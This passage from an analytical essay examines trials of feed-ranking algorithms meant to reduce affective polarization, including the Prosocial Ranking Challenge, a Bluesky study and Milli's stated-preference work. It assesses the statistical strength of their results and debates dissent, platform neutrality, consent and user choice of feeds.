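Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" produced statistically significant reductions in polarization, but they may not be the two most effective algorithms, because the intervals overlap heavily. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, acknowledges that there was too little statistical power to tell the algorithms apart, so the weak result for "Diverse Approval" is not good evidence against bridging-based ranking.

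The researchers found no significant change in empathy for the other party, well-being or support for partisan violence. News knowledge did not change significantly either, even among people who received extra news. The result on violence is fairly informative because its confidence interval excludes a reduction of more than about 0.015 standard deviations. Broockman, Kalla and Westwood likewise found no effect on support for democratic norms.

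### How strong the evidence is

The trial's preregistration, a public plan filed before the algorithms were switched on, listed ten primary outcomes. Neither the plan's public entry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), nor the paper mentions a correction for testing so many. If the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would still have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

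The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.005. The decline in users' reported experience, with a p-value of about 0.002, would meet this threshold, but the reduction in polarization, at about 0.02, would not. This standard is arguably too strict for polarization, since reducing it was the trial's main purpose and Piccardi and colleagues had already found an effect in the same direction. All five estimates also point toward less polarization, but this is weaker support than it looks because the algorithms share one control group, and an unusual control group would have skewed all five in the same direction.

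Only 3,739 people, 40 percent of the sample, answered the last survey. People with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so dropout probably didn't create the effect, though it did make the estimate less precise. The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem for the claim that the effect lasts. The last survey came three to four months after the algorithms started, not six, and the reported effect is an average over both follow-up surveys. At the first follow-up, three of the algorithms had been running on Facebook for only a week or two. The paper does not report the January effect separately.

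The 1.5-degree figure is also less certain than the result for the whole index. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 degrees to a rise of 0.1, so it narrowly includes zero. It is not directly comparable with the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues measured, although Stray and colleagues call the two effects similar. Piccardi's figure is a rise in warmth toward the other party, while Stray's is a fall in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other, which can also shrink when people cool toward their own side.

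Stray and colleagues report that warmth toward the other party rose by 0.025 standard deviations and warmth toward people's own party fell by 0.028, though neither change was significant by itself. If the change in the thermometer gap split in the same proportion, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees, a third of Piccardi's estimate. The trial is therefore better evidence that the gap between partisans' feelings about the two parties narrowed than that partisans came to like their opponents more.

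It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X during the initial period, the estimated fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. X may account for much of the effect, or the remaining sample may have been too small to detect it.

An effect this small is also consistent with some of the earlier null results. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that switching on X's algorithm changed an index of polarization and partisanship by −0.004 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.035, so they could have missed a change as small as the one Stray and colleagues report.

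### Time online and users' experience

In the paper's headline figures, participants spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X, 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, although its subtitle describes reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement". The increase on X was roughly 11 percent, because participants spent only about three minutes a day on X in the browsers that the researchers tracked. The researchers do not know why the platforms differed.

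The preregistered measure, total time across the three platforms, fell by 0.19 minutes (11 seconds) out of about eight and a half minutes a day. The decline was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

These figures probably describe the two Jigsaw-based algorithms rather than all five. They match the paper's separate results for those two almost to the last digit, whereas a simple average of the five estimates for X would be an increase of only 0.13 minutes. The likely cause is that the statistical model compares people who are equally far into the trial on the same date. It gives the control group the start date of the two Jigsaw-based algorithms, so users of the other three, which started about a month later, have almost nobody to be compared with.

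The results for single algorithms support the subtitle better. The two that significantly reduced polarization cut total time by only about two to four seconds a day, but the margins of error allow for a loss of around 4 percent, which a large platform would not consider small. Diverse Approval did significantly reduce total time, by 18 seconds.

Users' reported experience got worse by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The survey asked whether people had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and that the changes pushed out posts users valued. The last explanation explains less of the decline, because Diverse Approval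 also replaced posts and had almost no effect on reported experience.

A newer trial on Bluesky, a smaller social network, suggests that a feed can be less hostile without being less pleasant. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes how William Brady and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one downranked toxic posts and people who post constantly. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based feed did. The engagement-based feed also made users see their network as more hostile to the other party than the chronological feed did. The university does not report whether users' own feelings toward the other party changed.

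### Would a full rollout do more?

Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm for everyone. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarized might also share less divisive material, which would affect their friends, and journalists and politicians might write more constructively if constructive posts spread further. The trial could not produce these last two effects because its participants were a tiny fraction of each platform's users.

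The trial's data partly support the argument about phones. About half the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, while the extension recorded an average of eight and a half minutes on the three platforms. The extension probably didn't alter most of what these people saw. But nobody knows whether altering ten times as much of a person's feed would have ten times the effect, and it might also make the experience ten times worse.

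The argument about incentives is plausible because publishers and parties seem to have responded to Facebook's 2018 ranking change, but they could also respond to a new ranking in unhelpful ways. If the software rewards compassion and personal stories, a campaign can attack its opponents through a moving story about one of their victims. Nobody has a reason to try this in a trial with a few thousand users, so the trial's results may be too favorable in that respect. It is reasonable to predict a gain from a full rollout, but none of these trials tested that prediction.

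The same uncertainty affects the comparison with other ways of reducing polarization. *Why depolarization is hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined many earlier experiments and found an average improvement of 5.4 degrees, more than three times the 1.5 degrees in Stray's trial. Most of those experiments used a single session, and the review raised serious doubts about whether the effects last and whether such sessions could reach whole populations. A platform, by contrast, can apply a ranking change to every user and keep it running. In its summary, Stray's team calls the effects of such a change permanent and potentially compounding, but it has not shown that they grow over time or outlast the altered feed.

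Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, which will let people on Bluesky and related apps choose or create feeds of this kind. It will put the algorithms into everyday use, including on phones. But people who choose a less hostile feed are probably not typical users, and politicians have little reason to change how they write until a ranking reaches most of their audience.

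## User autonomy, neutrality and dissent

Even if a new ranking reliably made partisans less hostile, a platform could be wrong to impose it. Critics fear that it would quiet people who have good reason to be angry, or favor one party over the other. Imposing it also raises a question of consent, because the company would be trying to change how millions of people feel about their opponents.

### Dissent

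Aviv Ovadya made an early case for bridging-based ranking in a working paper for Harvard's Belfer Center. Austin Clyde (2022), in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, agreed that engagement-based ranking serves democracy badly but thought bridging-based ranking was dangerous too. Clyde argued that a system optimized for bridging treats opinions as more or less extreme and can improve its score by showing fewer of the extreme ones. It therefore treats pluralism as a problem to reduce, although democracy depends on people being free to form dissenting opinions. Clyde thought society sometimes needs extremes to move forward, and asked whether climate advocates should have to soften alarming news.

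Clyde contrasts bridging feeds with mini-publics, in which a diverse group of citizens spends a few days discussing an issue with the help of moderators and experts. Participants often become less polarized, but Clyde considers the process democratic because they leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection. Someone scrolling through a bridging feed sees calmer posts but doesn't deliberate.

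Supporters reply that they target hostility, not positions. Conflict transformation aims to preserve the dispute but change how people conduct it, and Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people can approve of a post without agreeing with it. Whether supporters are right depends on what the software measures.

Suppose a scientist posts that a coastal town will probably flood every year by 2050 unless the government changes course. Piccardi and colleagues' method would leave this post alone, because it expresses no contempt for opponents or for democracy. A classifier that demotes fearmongering might demote the post by mistake, even though the warning is accurate. Ranking by diverse approval would be worse, because the post would score badly if one party's supporters disliked it, however polite and accurate it was.

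The scientist might then do better with a post about how everyone should care for the coast. *Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, an article from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, warns that people agree more easily on platitudes than on precise terms, so ranking by common ground can push vague statements to the top. In its example, online dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders produced five demands with over 90 percent support on each side. But some of the highest-ranked "values" and "visions" were vague, which is close to the softening that Clyde predicted.

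A minority's grievance is a harder case. In the earlier example, post Z described one of group B's grievances without attacking anyone, but it lost first place in group B's own feed because the majority disliked it.

A moderate weight on bridging might keep the grievance at the top of group B's feed. With the earlier figures, the shared proposal ranks above the attack in group A's feed once bridging gets about 47 percent of the weight, but it ranks above the grievance in group B's feed only at 60 percent. A weight of 55 percent would therefore demote the attack and leave the grievance first for the people it concerns. But if 75 percent of group B liked the grievance, instead of 95 percent, it would lose first place at a weight of about 45 percent, before the attack did, so no single weight is safe for every minority.

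Software that scores posts by tone is hardest on justified anger. The constructiveness score in MySky, a feed on Bluesky, marks down moral outrage, as did one of the algorithms in Stray's trial. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026), which describes MySky, insists that anger can be constructive. But if the tenants from the earlier example write that their eviction is a disgrace, a classifier that marks down their post is working as designed.

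Downranking a narrower range of posts would help. Under the method of Piccardi and colleagues, the tenants could express fury without losing their audience, because anger alone does not make a post count as hostile. It is unclear whether a platform also needs to downrank outrage. Stray and colleagues take their results as a hint that downranking matters, but they could not distinguish between the algorithms' effects in the trial and did not test outrage separately from insults and threats.

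The reply to Clyde therefore works for rankings that target contempt for opponents, but much less well for those that reward general approval or a pleasant tone. Ovadya and Thorburn concede further risks that would remain even with a good classifier. Destructive conflict may drive social change, so reducing it could slow that change. Many people would say some divides should not be bridged, such as those with groups that do not respect human rights. Changing what people pay attention to also does nothing about economic inequality or past injustice. Finally, anyone who learns how to make conflict less destructive could use the same tools to make it worse.

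Ovadya and Thorburn answer that critics should weigh these risks against those of engagement-based ranking, which rarely gets such scrutiny. This is a good reply to someone who wants to keep the current system, but Clyde does not want to keep it either.

### Neutrality

Another objection is that platforms should stay neutral and leave political feelings alone. Stray told Hendrix that neutrality is impossible. A feed has to put something first, and that choice affects what people read and how they react. The system will have effects even if nobody specifies what it should do, and people may not like them.

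Chronological feeds are not neutral, because they favor whoever posts most often. In a working paper, Ovadya calls them a "copout" and notes signs that messaging services in Kenya, India and Brazil have had many of the same problems as engagement-based social media.

Stray's argument refutes the claim that the present ranking is neutral, but it does not show that all rankings are equally partisan, that reducing hostility is a legitimate aim, or that a company should be the one to choose it. Similarly, a city cannot draw a neutral bus map, since every route helps some streets more than others, but residents can still object if every bus passes the mayor's house or if the bus company drew the map without asking anyone. *Position*, a paper on political bias in AI models, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz's related point that neutrality "can be a matter of degree".

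People who ask for neutrality may want different things. Some want a platform to apply the same rule to every post, while others want the parties to fare equally well. These goals conflict whenever one party's supporters post more hostile material.

Suppose the supporters of two parties each publish 1,000 posts, and each post normally gets 100 views. Ten percent of the first party's posts are hostile, compared with 4 percent of the second party's. The platform cuts the views of every hostile post by 90 percent. The first party's total falls from 100,000 views to 91,000, and the second party's falls to 96,400. To hold both losses to 3.6 percent, the platform would have to leave 60 of the first party's 100 hostile posts alone, so the same insult would rank higher or lower depending on which party its author supports.

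Equal treatment is easier to defend, because the first party's supporters can recover their audience by insulting people less. But this holds only if the classifier is about equally accurate for both parties, and the platform can check that only by comparing the classifier's error rates for each party.

A rule can also disadvantage one side without mentioning any party. Stray gave Hendrix the example of a platform that shows news only from the top ten journalism organizations. Most of those would be liberal outlets, so conservatives would lose more of their usual sources. Stray added that people are not right just because they are upset. Still, conservatives would have a fair complaint, since fame is a poor measure of accuracy and the rule would also exclude small outlets of every kind.

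Stray and colleagues describe their algorithms as attempts to create "impartial mediators". Many peacebuilders doubt that anyone can be impartial in a bitter conflict, and aim instead to be "multi-partial". Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* defines this as engaging all sides fairly without necessarily treating them as morally equivalent. A multi-partial feed would apply the same rule on insults to both sides and help each side's best arguments reach the other.

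One weakness of the comparison is that people in a dispute usually agree to a mediator and can walk out. Social media users never appointed the platform to this role, and many would not. About seven in ten Americans say social media companies have too much power in politics, according to the Pew Research Center report *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026).

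Stray agrees that a few technology executives and engineers should not make these choices. He wants people outside the companies to reach a consensus on what platforms should aim for. He also wants companies to publish something like court proceedings for each ranking change, explaining their goal, the data they had and the reasons for their decision. Outsiders could then check a company's results against measures the public agreed on.

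One candidate for such a measure comes from Stray's work on AI chatbots. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes "maximum equal approval", meaning that the same percentage of people on each side of a controversial question should say an answer fairly includes their view, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. An answer approved by 60 percent of each side would be balanced, but one approved by 90 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other would not. Stray and four co-authors have since worked to turn the idea into a benchmark in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026).

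A platform could similarly ask people in both parties whether its ranking treats their side fairly. But a party that gains from hostile posts could veto any change by telling its supporters to say no. A mini-public might be harder to manipulate, because its members would have to hear the other side and discuss their reasons. It would also give the people affected some of the deliberation that Clyde finds missing from bridging feeds, though Clyde doubts that any single metric can support democracy.

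### Influence and consent

A fair ranking could still fail to respect its users by manipulating them or overriding their choices. Almost everything people read influences them, and this is usually acceptable. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgment, often by staying hidden. A platform overrides a choice when it gives people something other than what they asked for.

A feed that shows someone a good argument from the other party influences them. If the system learned when a user was lonely and picked those moments to moderate their political views, that would be manipulation. Burying posts from an account the user chose to follow at least partly overrides that choice.

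Stray told Hendrix that trying to influence people is not illegitimate in itself, since education and public health do it too. He also admitted that it is scary to think of machines learning about individuals to move them in a particular direction. The comparison shows that large-scale influence can be acceptable, but schools and health departments work under conditions that platforms do not. Pupils know they are in a classroom, and voters can replace the officials who set the curriculum. A user may never find out that their feed has been privately adjusted to make them dislike a party less.

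A platform could answer much of this worry by explaining what its ranking is for and letting people opt out. But many people never change a default setting, and users may not notice that a control is nearly useless. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) distinguishes feeling in control from having control. Placebo controls can make users more satisfied, while people may fail to notice even large effects of controls that work. A platform would therefore need to test whether people can find the opt-out and whether it changes what they see.

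Everyone in Stray's trial had given informed consent, so it is not a precedent for skipping consent. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so a company cannot assume that users would approve afterward.

Some people would argue that an opt-out gives users too much freedom. Stray, Halevy and colleagues ask whether a platform should refuse to show dieting videos to someone who seems to have an eating disorder, even if that person wants them. Hostile political posts do more of their harm to other people, which is usually a better reason to limit someone's choices than harm to the person themselves. But letting a company act on that reason is more dangerous in politics, where it may have interests of its own.

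### What users say they want

Platforms can argue that engagement-based ranking already respects autonomy because it gives people what they choose to click on. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

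Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's choices also made them feel worse about the other party. Clicks are therefore a particularly poor guide to what people want from political content.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on these answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, and fewer of its tweets attacked a political group.

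But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and the effect on how readers felt about the two parties did not differ significantly from that of the engagement-based feed. Giving people what they ask for may shield them from attacks on their own side while still showing them attacks on their opponents.

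Milli and colleagues then broke ties between tweets a user had rated equally by whether they expressed hostility toward a political group, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. It also never placed a tweet above one that the user had rated higher, so it didn't override anyone's stated preferences. The ranking had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the result shows that such a reduction is possible but not how large it would be on a full platform. Platforms also rarely know users' stated preferences and would have to predict most of them.

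### Letting users choose

Letting people choose their own ranking respects their autonomy more directly. *Making Media Pluralism Work in the Age of Algorithms* (Reviglio, 2025) describes a proposal called "algorithmic pluralism", which would let users pick feeds made by outside companies, newspapers or other groups.

MySky, which is connected to the GreenEarth project, already offers something like this on Bluesky. Users choose where posts come from, such as accounts they follow or popular posts elsewhere on the network, and how much weight to give predicted engagement and constructiveness. They can also ask why a post appeared. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026, though this includes anyone who turned the settings toward engagement.

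Letting users set the weights themselves resolves most of the objection about consent, but it helps dissenters less. Someone who thinks the constructiveness score is unfair to angry protesters can lower its weight in their own feed, but the protesters cannot lower it in everyone else's.

Surveys suggest that many people do not want an algorithm to rank their feeds. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 percent preferred chronological feeds and 44 percent algorithmic ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026), an Italian news report on the survey, suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it, but it may also be that people who like the algorithm use social media more. The people who see the most posts are thus the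 least likely to leave engagement-based ranking. In trials so far, chronological feeds have not measurably reduced affective polarization.

Some governments are moving toward giving users a choice by law. Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) reports that Australia's parliament passed online safety laws with a provision on algorithms in November 2026, after a campaign to let users choose whether to have a recommendation feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, had described the government's plan as a switch to chronological feeds by default. If such a law covers all recommendation algorithms, it will protect users from engagement-based ranking, but it will also limit feeds designed to reduce hostility to users who ask for them.

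Someone who enjoys attacking the other party has little reason to ask, and anyone who does install MySky can still turn up engagement.

The number of people who would have to switch to a constructive feed before politicians wrote differently depends on how far each kind of post spreads. Suppose that on an engagement-based feed, a politician's hostile post reaches 100 of every 1,000 followers and a calm post reaches 60. On a constructive feed, the hostile post reaches 20 and the calm one 80. If a tenth of the followers use the constructive feed, the hostile post still reaches 92 of every 1,000 followers, compared with 62 for the calm one. The calm post reaches more followers than the hostile one only once more than 40 percent have switched.

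A platform could pass that threshold quickly by making the constructive feed its default, but then the company would again be choosing for everyone. *Platform Federalism* (Monteiro, 2026) argues that rules about procedures and reporting leave platforms in charge, and instead proposes building collective power among users. For ranking, this could mean that a community's members vote on its default feed and anyone who disagrees can switch. A default chosen this way could reach enough people to affect what politicians write, and it would have a better claim to users' consent than one chosen by a company.
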